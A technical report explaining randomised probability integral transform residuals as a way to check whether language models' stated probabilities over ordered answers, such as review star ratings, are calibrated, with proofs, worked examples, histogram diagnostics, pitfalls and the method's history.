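# Randomised probability integral transform residuals for checking the calibration of language models' probabilities over ordered answers

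## Probabilities over ordered answers and what calibration means

A large language model can answer a question with a set of probabilities instead of a single choice. For example, a model asked to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text of a product review might assign 5% to one star, 5% to two, 15% to three, 45% to four and 30% to five. The reviewer's actual rating, say four stars, is the correct answer. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) used this set-up to test four open-weight models on Amazon reviews of music, beauty products and software.

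A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers prove correct. If a calibrated model gives many reviews a 30% chance of having five stars, about 30% of them should have five stars. Randomised probability integral transform (PIT) residuals can be used to check calibration when the possible answers form an ordered scale. Each set of probabilities is combined with the correct answer to produce one residual, a number between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are right, the residuals spread evenly over this interval.

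### The ordered scale

An ordinal answer is one of a finite set of categories that have a natural order but no fixed distances between them. Five stars are better than four, and four are better than three, but the two steps need not be equally large. The stated distribution is the full set of probabilities that the model gives for one question, and the outcome, Y, is the category that proves correct. Adding up the probabilities from the bottom of the scale gives the cumulative distribution function, F, where F(y) is the stated probability of category y or any lower one. In the example, F takes the values 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.70 and 1. The individual probabilities, written f, are the jumps between these values, so f(4) = F(4) − F(3) = 0.45.

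Computing F(3) requires knowing which categories lie at or below three stars, but not how far apart they are. With the labels 1 to 5, the example has a mean of 3.9 stars. Labelling the top category 10 instead of 5 raises the mean to 5.4 but leaves F unchanged at every category. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) prove in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that relabelling the categories without changing their order does not affect whether a forecast is calibrated, under any of the definitions that apply to ordered outcomes. Reversing the scale also keeps the residuals uniform, but shuffling the categories can make them non-uniform. Resin and colleagues describe a forecast over three classes whose residuals stop being uniform when the labels of classes 2 and 3 are swapped.

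Many standard tools for correcting a model's probabilities ignore the order of the answers, so they can reverse the order of its predictions. Wang and colleagues fitted two of these tools, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration, on 20 labelled texts at a time. In roughly half to three quarters of the fits, there was at least one pair of neighbouring categories where the corrected prediction was lower when the model was confident in the higher category than when it was confident in the lower one.

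### Three ways to obtain a distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token-probability distribution is built from these probabilities for the answer options. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), for instance, took the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and rescaled them to sum to 1. Such probabilities also exist whenever one model scores another model's output, but according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), most earlier research kept only the most likely score or a single sampled score.

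A verbalised distribution is one the model writes out as text. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompt the model for all possible answers and a probability for each, and instruct it to make the probabilities sum to 1. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, ask models survey questions such as "How much do you trust vaccines?" three times in this way and average the replies.

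To estimate a sampled distribution, one asks the model the same question repeatedly, takes a single answer each time, and counts how often each answer appears. Kambhatla and colleagues drew five answers per question. With five answers, every estimated probability is a multiple of 20%, so a category with a small but nonzero probability will usually get an estimate of zero.

The three routes can disagree, even for one model and one question. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models in the prompt how biased a coin was. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly off, whereas the probabilities that the models wrote out were much closer. Those models are old now, but a calibration finding still applies only to the model and route tested, including the details of the route. Huang, Diggans and colleagues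 (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, collected up to 20 verbalised distributions per prompt and used their mean, which is a different forecast from any one of the 20. F therefore has to represent the output of the whole procedure.

### Auto-calibration and marginal calibration

Suppose someone draws a question at random from a large pool. The stated distribution F is then random, because it depends on the question drawn, and so is the outcome Y. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) used a joint probability law Q for the pair (F, Y) as the formal basis for studying forecasts. This set-up does not require each question to have a hidden "true probability". Dawid (2014) stresses in *On Individual Risk* that it is enough to compare the forecasts with what happened.

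Auto-calibration is the property that, among questions given the same stated distribution, outcomes occur with exactly the stated probabilities:

Q(Y = y | F) = f(y) for every category y.

Marginal calibration asks only that each category's overall frequency equal its average stated probability, where E denotes the average over the pool:

Q(Y = y) = E[f(y)] for every category y.

For example, the model might give distribution A to 100 of 200 reviews and distribution B to the other 100.

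| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Distribution B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average over the pool | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.175 |

Apart from chance variation, auto-calibration means that the 100 reviews with distribution A have 5, 5, 15, 45 and 30 ratings of one to five stars, and the 100 reviews with distribution B have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5. Marginal calibration requires only that the whole pool of 200 has 45, 35, 30, 55 and 35. Adding up the two groups gives these totals, so auto-calibration implies marginal calibration. If the two groups swapped outcomes, the model would be optimistic about the bad reviews and pessimistic about the good ones. The totals would stay the same, so the model would still be marginally calibrated, even though its probabilities would be close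 to worthless for any single review.

Sampled distributions give a less contrived example. If reviews get five stars half the time and a model's random answers follow the same odds, five sampled answers will all be "five stars" for one review in 32. For those reviews, the sampled distribution puts 100% on a category that occurs only half the time. The errors cancel when averaged over the pool. Resin and colleagues prove that, in general, a distribution built from a finite random sample of the right distribution is marginally calibrated but fails auto-calibration.

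Even auto-calibrated forecasts can differ widely in how informative they are. Dawid's example is a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days. These forecasts are calibrated, and so are those of a colleague who always announces 0 or 100% and is always right. A model that ignored the text of the reviews and gave every review in the pool the average distribution in the table's last row would also be auto-calibrated.

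The names vary between fields. Resin and colleagues note that some machine-learning authors call auto-calibration "canonical calibration" and use "marginal calibration" for a stronger, category-by-category property.

Auto-calibration is the natural goal, but it is hard to check directly. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) note in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the definition requires several questions with the same stated distribution, and that such repeats may be scarce when there are more than two categories. Even if a model rounded every probability to the nearest 5%, five categories would allow 10,626 different distributions. Practical checks therefore test weaker properties that auto-calibration implies. One of these is the uniformity of the residuals, which statisticians call probabilistic calibration.

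### One outcome or many respondents

Unlike a review, which has one author and one rating, a survey question has many respondents, and the share who pick each category forms a distribution that can be compared with F. Kambhatla and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how much people trust doctors and nurses. Their example model assigns 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% to the answers from "a lot" to "not at all", while the human shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, so this one question is enough to show the mismatch. They measure it with the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how many categories it has to cross, here 0.55 category-steps. This respects the order of the answers but treats every step as equally long.

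Comparing a model's probabilities directly with human shares is also noisy, because the shares usually come from a sample. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) notes that, for comments with five labels each, a model whose probabilities exactly matched the split in the full pool of annotators could still not match the five sampled labels.

A more serious mistake is to treat the population's majority answer as the outcome. Baan and colleagues tested a forecaster that reported the human shares for each item exactly. Its calibration error against majority labels, by the usual measure, was 0.25, worse than an ordinary trained classifier's 0.14. Corrections fitted to majority labels go wrong for the same reason. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster of cases. A standard correction reduced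 the error against the majority label from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against labels drawn from the annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The randomised PIT residual is mainly for questions with one outcome each. Someone who has many respondents per question can usually learn more by comparing the distributions directly. If they still want residuals, Y should be the answer of one respondent picked at random, because that answer follows the population's shares. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, corrections fitted with one randomly chosen annotation per case did as well as those fitted to the full distributions.

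### Why a check has to pool questions

Each question has only one outcome, so a single question cannot show whether its stated distribution was right. Suppose the review in the opening example had come with one star, which the model gave a 5% chance. That would count only slightly against the model, because things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. One case can refute a stated probability only if that probability is exactly zero. Dawid makes the same observation about a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. Over 10,000 deals the success rate will be near 75%, but on a single deal it can only be 0 or 100%.

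Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the difference between predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 for a binary event in terms of counts. One expects about 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 to happen, and about 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9. On this view, calibration is a property of a set of predictions. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove that when no case recurs exactly, no procedure can verify from a finite dataset that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated for each individual case, unless the standard is trivially loose.

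So the outcomes have to come from many questions, most of which have different stated distributions. The residual makes these outcomes comparable. If a question's stated distribution F is right, its residual is uniformly distributed whatever the shape of F, so the residuals from all the questions can go into one histogram.

### What checks of the top answer leave out

Most calibration checks for language models pool questions in a simpler way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that for each question the standard metrics need a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. Expected calibration error, the best known, sorts questions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its number of questions.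 When the confidence score is the probability of the model's top category, the calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the other categories.

A model can pass such a check even if its probabilities for the other answers are badly wrong. Resin and colleagues give an example in which a forecast assigns 40%, 30% and 30% to three classes that occur 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The top answer is correct as often as the forecast predicts, so the calibration error is zero. But if the classes are mild, moderate and severe, the forecast overstates the chance of a severe case by a factor of three.

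The loss is greater still on an ordered scale, because "incorrect" covers both near and distant misses. If the model's top answer is four stars, ratings of five and one count as the same error. Resin and colleagues suggest supplementing the confidence check with a test of marginal calibration and a table of predicted against actual categories. These would catch the overstated severe cases, but their results would not change if someone shuffled the scale. The randomised PIT residual depends on how much probability the model placed on the outcome and below it, so one-star and five-star ratings put the residual at opposite ends of the interval.

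## How the randomised residual is built and why it is uniform

The probability integral transform (PIT) is easiest to see with an outcome that varies over a continuum, such as tomorrow's temperature. A forecaster states a distribution with cumulative distribution function F, someone measures the temperature Y, and the transform is F(Y), the probability that the forecast gave to temperatures no higher than the actual one. A value of 0.8 means that the temperature landed on the forecast's 80th percentile. If the forecast is right, 80% of outcomes fall at or below its 80th percentile, 30% at or below its 30th, and likewise at every other level. A variable with this property is uniform between 0 and 1. In symbols, for any z between 0 and 1,

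P(F(Y) ≤ z) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(z)) = F(F⁻¹(z)) = z,

where F⁻¹(z) is the temperature at which F reaches z. The last step needs a temperature at which F equals z exactly. A continuous F passes through every value between 0 and 1, so there always is one. With a handful of categories, F jumps from one value to the next, and the argument breaks down.

### Why F(Y) fails on an ordinal scale

Suppose a model states these probabilities for a five-category question. The table writes F(y−) for the stated probability of falling strictly below category y.

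| Category y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, f(y) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Any lower category, F(y−) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| This category or lower, F(y) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The simple PIT, F(Y), can take only the five values in the last row. Even if the stated probabilities are exactly right, its average is

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.63,

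whereas a uniform variable averages 0.50. A uniform variable also falls at or below 0.5 half the time, and F(Y) does so only 30% of the time.

The excess comes from ties. F(Y) is the chance that a second, independent draw from the same distribution is no higher than Y. For a continuous outcome, the two draws practically never coincide, so each is lower half the time and F(Y) averages 0.5. Two draws from five categories often coincide, and F(Y) includes the full probability of a tie. Its average is therefore 0.5 plus half the chance of a tie, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.26.

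This matters mainly because the chance of a tie varies between stated distributions. The average of F(Y) is 0.66 for the star-rating distribution at the start of the report, and 1 for a model that puts all its probability on one category and is always right. In a pool of many questions, the distribution that F(Y) should follow therefore depends on the mix of stated distributions. Resin and colleagues point out that it is generally not uniform, even under auto-calibration.

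### The formula

The randomised PIT residual replaces the single value F(Y) with a random point between F(Y−) and F(Y):

Z = F(Y−) + U[F(Y) − F(Y−)],

where U is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of both F and Y. The bracket equals f(Y), the stated probability of the category that occurred. In effect, the five categories divide the interval from 0 to 1 into five stretches, each as long as its category's stated probability, and Z is a random point in the stretch for the outcome.

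In the example, suppose the outcome is category 4 and the random draw is U = 0.35. The stretch for category 4 runs from 0.70 to 0.90, so

Z = 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.77.

A different draw of U would have given a different residual between 0.70 and 0.90. The interval is as wide as the outcome's stated probability, so the draw has little effect on Z for an unlikely outcome but can put Z almost anywhere from 0 to 1 when the stated probability is 0.9. This randomness adds noise, which non-random variants avoid.

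The randomisation resembles jittering, which shifts overlapping points on a plot slightly to separate them. Dunn and Smyth (1996) explain in *Randomized Quantile Residuals* that jittering adds noise to the outcome itself, whereas their method adds noise on the scale of cumulative probability, over a range equal to the probability of the observed category. They describe this as the least randomisation that makes the residuals continuous.

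An ordinary residual is the observed value minus the predicted value, but subtraction makes no sense for categories without fixed distances between them. Kay (2024), in *Extracting and visualizing tidy residuals from Bayesian models*, requested residuals for an ordinal regression from the statistical package brms, which returned an error because predictive errors are not defined for such models. Kay instead computed the randomised residual from simulated predictions. The lower end of the interval from which the residual is drawn was the share of simulations below the observed category, and the upper end was the share at or below it. For a language model's sampled distribution, the interval can be computed from the samples in the same way.

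### The normal-scale version

Dunn and Smyth then convert the residual Z into the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, Φ⁻¹(Z), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The residual of 0.77 becomes about 0.74, because 77% of a standard normal distribution lies below 0.74. The converted residual is standard normal exactly when Z is uniform, and the conversion loses no information.

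They chose the normal scale because, they argue, most people who read residual plots are used to normal variation. They also argue that a bounded scale adds a visual pattern at its boundary and makes it hard to tell a large residual from an outlier. Residuals of 0.99 and 0.9999 look nearly identical on the uniform scale, but on the normal scale they are 2.3 and 3.7.

They mainly used the residual to find faults in regression models. In one simulation of 60 observations, each a count from 0 to 3, the model wrongly assumed a straight-line effect where the true effect was curved. Conventional residuals lay on four parallel curves, one for each possible count, which hid any other pattern. The randomised residuals showed the curvature clearly.

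The uniform scale has an advantage for checking calibration because the height of the histogram has a direct meaning, which follows from the proof of uniformity.

### Proof for one stated distribution

Suppose first that every question receives the same stated distribution F, and that each category y occurs with its stated probability f(y). In *Randomized Predictive P-values*, Feng, Sadeghpour and Li (2019) prove that the residual is uniform for discrete outcomes by considering each category separately.

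If the outcome is category y, Z is uniform over a stretch of length f(y). Its density there, meaning the probability per unit of length, is 1/f(y). That outcome occurs with probability f(y). Multiplying the two gives

f(y) × 1/f(y) = 1.

The stretches don't overlap, and together they cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The density of Z is therefore 1 everywhere on that interval, so Z is uniform. A rare category contributes fewer residuals than a common one, but they fall in a proportionally shorter stretch, so the density is the same in both.

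The same result follows from adding up probabilities. To find the chance that Z is at most 0.77 in the example, note that outcomes 1, 2 and 3 always put Z below 0.77, and together they have probability 0.70. Outcome 4 has probability 0.20, and it puts Z at or below 0.77 only when U is at most 0.35, which contributes 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07. Outcome 5 contributes nothing. The total is 0.77, as it should be. For a general z that falls in the stretch of category k,

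P(Z ≤ z) = F(k−) + f(k) × [z − F(k−)]/f(k) = z.

If category y occurs with probability g(y) instead of the stated f(y), the density of the residuals over its stretch becomes g(y)/f(y). Feng and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 simulated outcomes in three categories, which occur 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. With those probabilities as the model, the histogram of residuals is flat. With 10%, 80% and 10% instead, a quarter of the residuals fall in the lowest tenth of the interval and a quarter in the highest tenth, each at a density of 2.5. The remaining half, from the middle category, are spread over a stretch of length 0.8 at a density of 0.625.

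### When the stated distribution varies

A language model gives different distributions to different questions, so the proof has to cover a random F. Under auto-calibration, the proof for a single distribution applies within each group of questions that share the same F:

Q(Z ≤ z | F) = z for every z between 0 and 1.

Averaging over all the stated distributions in the pool leaves z unchanged, so Q(Z ≤ z) = z and the pooled residuals are uniform. Auto-calibration therefore implies probabilistic calibration.

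In the earlier table of 200 reviews, distribution A gives one to three stars a total probability of 0.25, so a residual Z at or below 0.25 means a rating of at most three stars, which happens 25% of the time. Under distribution B, the interval for one star runs from 0 to 0.40. One-star ratings make up 40% of the outcomes, and 0.25/0.40 = 62.5% of them have Z at or below 0.25, which again gives 25% of all outcomes. The residuals follow the same distribution in both groups even though the cut points differ.

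Because the distribution of Z is the same whatever F is, Z is also independent of F, so knowing whether a stated distribution was confident, vague, optimistic or pessimistic doesn't help predict the residual. The converse holds too, because within a group that shares one F, the density of Z is g(y)/f(y), which equals 1 over every stretch only if g and f agree. Residuals are therefore uniform and independent of F exactly when the stated distributions are auto-calibrated. Uniformity in the pool alone is a weaker property, because errors in one group can offset errors in another.

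Gneiting and Ranjan prove a slightly more general result. They call a forecast ideal for a given body of information if it equals the distribution of the outcome given that information, and show that every ideal forecast has uniform residuals. Auto-calibration is the case where the information is F itself. If F were ideal for the full text of a review, Z would also be independent of the text, by the same argument. Auto-calibration does not guarantee this independence. For example, a model that gives every review the pool's average distribution is auto-calibrated and has uniform residuals, but they tend to be high for enthusiastic reviews and low for angry ones.

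### What the proof assumes

U must be drawn independently of both the outcome and the stated distribution. If a program drew U only from the upper half of its range whenever the outcome was category 4 or 5, no residual in the running example could fall between 0.70 and 0.80 or between 0.90 and 0.95, and a perfectly calibrated model would look miscalibrated. Each question also needs its own draw. A program that resets its random-number generator before every question might use U = 0.35 throughout, and questions with the example's distribution would then produce only the residuals 0.035, 0.17, 0.44, 0.77 and 0.935. Fixing U at one half restores the correct average of 0.5 but still leaves only five possible values for that distribution. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a standard test applied to such midpoint values rejected correct models far more often than its nominal 5%.

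The residuals require probabilities that sum to one. A model that writes out its probabilities may give 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, which total 0.95, so no residual can exceed 0.95. If the total is above one, some residuals could fall outside the interval from 0 to 1. Dividing each probability by the total makes them sum to one, but this is a choice about the forecast, since the evaluator could instead add the missing 0.05 to the top category. The residuals test whichever completed distribution the evaluator used. For the probabilities of all outcomes to sum to one, the categories must also cover every outcome that can occur, including "don't know" if respondents may choose it.

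The order of the categories must not depend on the outcome. Under auto-calibration, any order that meets this condition gives uniform residuals, because the proof never uses the meaning of the categories. The natural order still matters for detecting and interpreting errors. If someone always placed the category that occurred at the bottom of the scale, half the residuals in the running example would fall below 0.10 and none above 0.40, even though the probabilities are right.

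Something close to this mistake appears in *Diagnostics for categorical response models based on quantile residuals and distance measures* (Araripe, de Lara and colleagues, 2023), which extends the residual to categories that have no natural order. For a single answer, the lower end of the interval in its formula works out as the total probability of every category except the one that occurred. Z then always lies between 1 − f(Y) and 1, as if the category that occurred were always at the top of the scale. Such values are not uniform even for a correct model. Araripe and colleagues standardise them and judge them against simulations rather than a uniform distribution, which is a workable approach.

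The residuals are guaranteed to be uniform only if the outcomes played no part in fitting or adjusting F. In regression this condition usually fails, because the analyst estimates the model's parameters from the same outcomes that later go into the residuals. Each F is then already fitted partly to its own Y. Dunn and Smyth say that their residuals are exactly normal "apart from sampling variability" in the estimated parameters, and warn that ignoring this variability may be unrealistic when the number of parameters is not small compared with the number of observations. Feng and colleagues note that the residuals gather around 0.5 more than they should, though the effect is minor when observations far outnumber parameters. For complex models they recommend cross-validation, in which the prediction for each case comes from a model fitted without that case.

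An extreme example shows why the residuals cluster in the middle. Suppose the five categories are equally common, and a model has learned enough from the answers to give the correct category 60% every time, with 10% for each of the others. The stretch runs from 0 to 0.6 if the answer is category 1, and from 0.4 to 1 if it is category 5. All five stretches cover the region from 0.4 to 0.6, so the density there is 1.67. Only one extends below 0.1, where the density is 0.33.

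Fitting a model to the same outcomes used to check it can also make the check nearly impossible to fail. Kay generated 100 values from a heavy-tailed distribution, rounded them into ordered categories and fitted an ordinal regression without predictors. The randomised residuals looked good, although this was not the model that had produced the data. One would expect a flat histogram here, because the model has a free cut point between every pair of neighbouring categories and can reproduce almost any set of observed frequencies. Kay instead took the result as a sign that ordinal regressions are robust.

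If a language model states its probabilities before anyone compares them with the answers, no parameters have been estimated from the test outcomes. Under auto-calibration, the residuals are then exactly uniform, whatever the number of questions. This is no longer guaranteed if the answers were in the model's training data, or if someone corrects the probabilities using the same questions on which they then check calibration. A correction fitted on separate questions preserves the guarantee.

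### Outcomes with a stated probability of zero

If the model gave zero probability to the category that occurs, F(Y) and F(Y−) are equal. The stretch between them then has no width, and Z falls on the boundary between the neighbouring stretches whatever the value of U. This does not affect the proof of uniformity, because such outcomes have zero probability under a correct forecast. A single such outcome therefore shows that the stated distribution is wrong.

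The histogram can hide the fact that an outcome given zero probability occurred. If the stated probabilities are 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 and category 1 occurs, the residual is exactly 0, at the edge of the plot. But if they are 0.20, 0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0.20 and category 3 occurs, the residual is 0.50, in the middle of the plot, where it looks like any other residual. So anyone using the residuals should count zero-probability outcomes separately.

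A residual of exactly 0 or 1 becomes infinite when converted to the normal scale, and plotting software may drop it. When Kay fitted a normal distribution to heavy-tailed data, the program removed one of the 100 residuals from the plot as "non-finite". A residual is exactly 0 or 1 when all the model's simulated predictions lie on one side of the observation, so the missing point was the worst miss in the data set. The remaining points still showed the poor fit, but in a milder case the dropped point might have been the only sign of it.

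When a distribution is built from a few sampled answers, a zero probability often means only that the sample missed the category. An outcome in that category then refutes the sampled distribution, but it is weak evidence about the model's own probabilities.

A common remedy is a small probability floor, such as adding 0.01 to each of the five probabilities and dividing by 1.05 so that they again sum to one. A category with zero probability then gets about 0.0095. If it is the lowest category and it occurs, Z falls between 0 and 0.0095, and its normal-scale value is finite, though below about −2.3. Most other residuals barely change. For example, the residual in the worked example goes from 0.770 to 0.765.

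The floor changes the forecast being tested, though. The original forecast gave the outcome zero probability, whereas the new one gives it a probability of about 1 in 105, so one occurrence proves little and evidence has to build up over many questions. With a floor of 0.001, the probability would be about 1 in 1,005 and the normal-scale residual would be below about −3.1. How extreme the residual is thus depends partly on the floor the evaluator picks, which is a reason to fix the floor before seeing the outcomes and to report how many of them originally had zero probability.

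### Origins of the method

The continuous transform is the older part. Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, extended it to several variables by passing each variable through its distribution given the earlier ones, which yields independent uniform numbers. Rosenblatt acknowledged that J. H. Curtiss and I. R. Savage had considered the same transformation. The purpose was already to check a distribution against data, and one suggested method was to divide the range of the transformed values into cells of equal probability and count the observations in each. But the argument assumed continuous distributions, which excludes ordinal answers.

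Adding a random component to discrete data makes it possible to apply methods for continuous data. Dunn and Smyth call this idea "very old" and refer readers to a 1950 discussion by E. S. Pearson.

Resin and colleagues credit Philip Dawid's 1984 paper with the principle that an assessment of forecasts should depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes, and they also cite it as an early study of probabilistic calibration. The principle suits language models because it lets an evaluator check the probabilities without knowing how the model arrived at them. The randomised residual follows the principle except that it also depends on the random draw U.

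Residuals of this family then appeared under several names. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models*, a guide to statistical software, lists Smith's "forecast distribution transformed residuals" (1985), Dunn and Smyth's "randomized quantile residuals" and Brockwell's "universal residuals" (2007). A closely related construction, the "distributional transform", is used in the theory of dependence between random variables. *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform* (Oertel, 2013) reports that Ludger Rüschendorf used it to give an elegant proof of a central theorem in that theory.

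Dunn and Smyth described the full method for discrete outcomes in 1996. They draw a value uniformly between F(Y−) and F(Y), then convert it to the normal scale. They state that the result is exactly normal but don't prove it, which Feng and colleagues give as one reason why statisticians were slow to adopt the method. Gneiting and Ranjan attribute the randomised transform, and its uniformity for any fixed distribution, to Brockwell's 2007 paper, but Dunn and Smyth had published the same construction eleven years earlier. Brockwell issued an *Acknowledgement of priority* for the 2007 paper in 2011.

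Gneiting and Ranjan extended the uniformity result from a single fixed distribution to a random F. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2013.

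## What uniform residuals show and what they miss

The proofs so far show that correct probabilities give uniform residuals. Anyone who uses the check has to reason in the other direction, from a flat histogram to the probabilities. How much they can infer depends on the number of categories and on whether the stated distribution varies between questions.

### The density of the pooled residuals

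As shown earlier, among questions with the same stated distribution the density over the stretch for category k is g(k)/f(k), the true probability divided by the stated one. In a mixed pool, one point z can lie in different categories' stretches for different questions. In the earlier table of 200 reviews, for instance, the point 0.5 lies in the four-star stretch under distribution A but in the two-star stretch under distribution B. Let k(z) be the category whose stretch contains z. The density of the pooled residuals is then the average of the ratio over all questions:

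h(z) = E[g(k(z)) / f(k(z))].

A value of 1.5 means that 50% more residuals land near z than would do so if the probabilities were right.

Suppose the two groups of reviews swap outcomes, which leaves the overall category totals correct. Reviews with distribution A now get four stars 10% of the time instead of 45%, and those with distribution B get two stars 5% of the time instead of 30%. At z = 0.5 the density of the residuals is the average of 0.10/0.45 and 0.05/0.30, which is 0.19. This is far below the uniform density of 1, so the error shows up in the residuals even though the category totals are correct.

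### Histogram shapes

Some common errors leave a recognisable shape. The table gives three examples in which one stated distribution applies to every question.

| Error | Stated probabilities | True probabilities | Density over the five stretches | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 each | 2, 1, 0.5, 1, 2 | U |
| Too wide | 0.20 each | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.5, 1, 2, 1, 0.5 | Hump |
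| One category too high | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 3, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Downward slope |

Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, explain that the histogram is U-shaped when prediction intervals are too narrow, because outcomes fall outside them too often and the residuals gather near 0 and 1. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump around one half. *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) adds that a skewed histogram indicates a forecast centred in the wrong place. All three errors are plausible for a language model, since Wang and colleagues list giving one star too many, spreading probability too widely and spreading it too narrowly among the known faults of such models.

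Gneiting and Ranjan use the variance of Z to distinguish a U shape from a hump. The variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, for a uniform variable, 0.121 in the "too narrow" example and 0.051 in the "too wide" one. Residuals can have a variance of 1/12 without being uniform.

They also prove that if several different forecasts each have uniform residuals, any weighted average of them has a residual variance below 1/12. This matters for work like that of Huang and colleagues, who averaged several distributions into one forecast. If all the residuals use the same U, the residual of the average forecast equals the average of the individual residuals, which varies less than they do because they do not always agree. Averaging calibrated distributions therefore produces one that is too wide, while averaging distributions that are too narrow may bring the result closer to calibration.

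### How opposite errors cancel

The shape of the residual histogram is a reliable guide to a model's errors only if most questions share the same kind of error. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, language models that rate on ordinal scales drift towards the middle. Suppose half the reviews in a pool are bad, and the model gives each of them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for one to five stars, when the true ones are 0.60, 0.24, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02. For the good half, both sets of probabilities are reversed. The density of the residuals then falls from 1.5 at the bottom of the interval to 0.4 at the top for the bad reviews, and rises from 0.4 to 1.5 for the good ones. In the whole pool it stays between 0.80 and 1.15, which would be hard to tell from a flat histogram with only a few hundred reviews.

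Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated a more extreme case, based on an example by Hamill. A chief forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centred half a standard deviation too high and another's half a standard deviation too low. The third student's are centred correctly but have a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, yet the share of residuals below any given level differs from its uniform value by at most 0.0032, and the histogram of 10,000 residuals looks flat. The two biased students' residuals together form a U-shaped histogram, the third student's form a hump-shaped one, and the two shapes almost exactly cancel when combined.

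These cancellations are only approximate. Whether exact cancellation is possible depends on the number of categories and on how F varies.

### One stated distribution for every question

If the model gives every question the same distribution, errors cannot cancel because there are no differing distributions to average over. The residuals are then uniform exactly when g(k) = f(k) for every category k, provided no stated probability is zero.

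In this setting, the histogram also shows how to correct the forecast, because multiplying each stated probability by the histogram's height over its stretch gives the true probability. In the "too narrow" example, the lowest category has a stated probability of 0.10 and a height of 2, so its true probability is 0.20. The height is the ratio of true to stated probability, for which Algeri and Zhang (2020), in *Exhaustive goodness-of-fit via smoothed inference and graphics*, use the established term "comparison density". They drew 50 values from a binomial distribution with 15 trials and compared them with a Poisson model of about the same mean. Their smoothed estimate of the ratio fell below 1 at both ends, because the Poisson model puts too much probability in the tails. Multiplying the model by this estimate moved it closer to the binomial distribution.

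This exact correspondence between histogram and forecast holds for a language model only if the model's forecast doesn't depend on its input, or if the evaluator looks only at questions for which the model gives the same distribution.

### Two categories

Gneiting and Ranjan show that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent when there are only two categories, such as "no" below "yes". Uniform residuals therefore show that, among questions given the same probability of "yes", the answer is "yes" with that probability, however much the stated probabilities vary between questions.

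To see why, let p be the stated probability of "no" and q the true probability of "no" among questions with that p. The stretch for "no" runs from 0 to p, where the density is q/p. The stretch for "yes" runs from p to 1, where the density is (1 − q)/(1 − p). These questions therefore add a single step to the pooled histogram, at the point p. If they make up a share w of the pool, the height of the step is

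w × [(1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p] = w × (p − q)/[p(1 − p)].

Questions with a different stated probability have their step at a different place in the histogram, so their steps cannot cancel this one. The histogram is flat only if every step is zero, which means q = p for every stated probability. Gneiting and Ranjan's proof extends this argument to stated probabilities that vary continuously.

For example, suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.3 on half the questions, where the true probability is 0.4, and 0.7 on the other half, where the true probability is 0.6. The overall frequency of "no" is 50%, matching the model's average prediction. But the density of the residuals is 1.10 below 0.3, 0.86 between 0.3 and 0.7, and 1.10 above 0.7, a U shape that indicates overconfidence.

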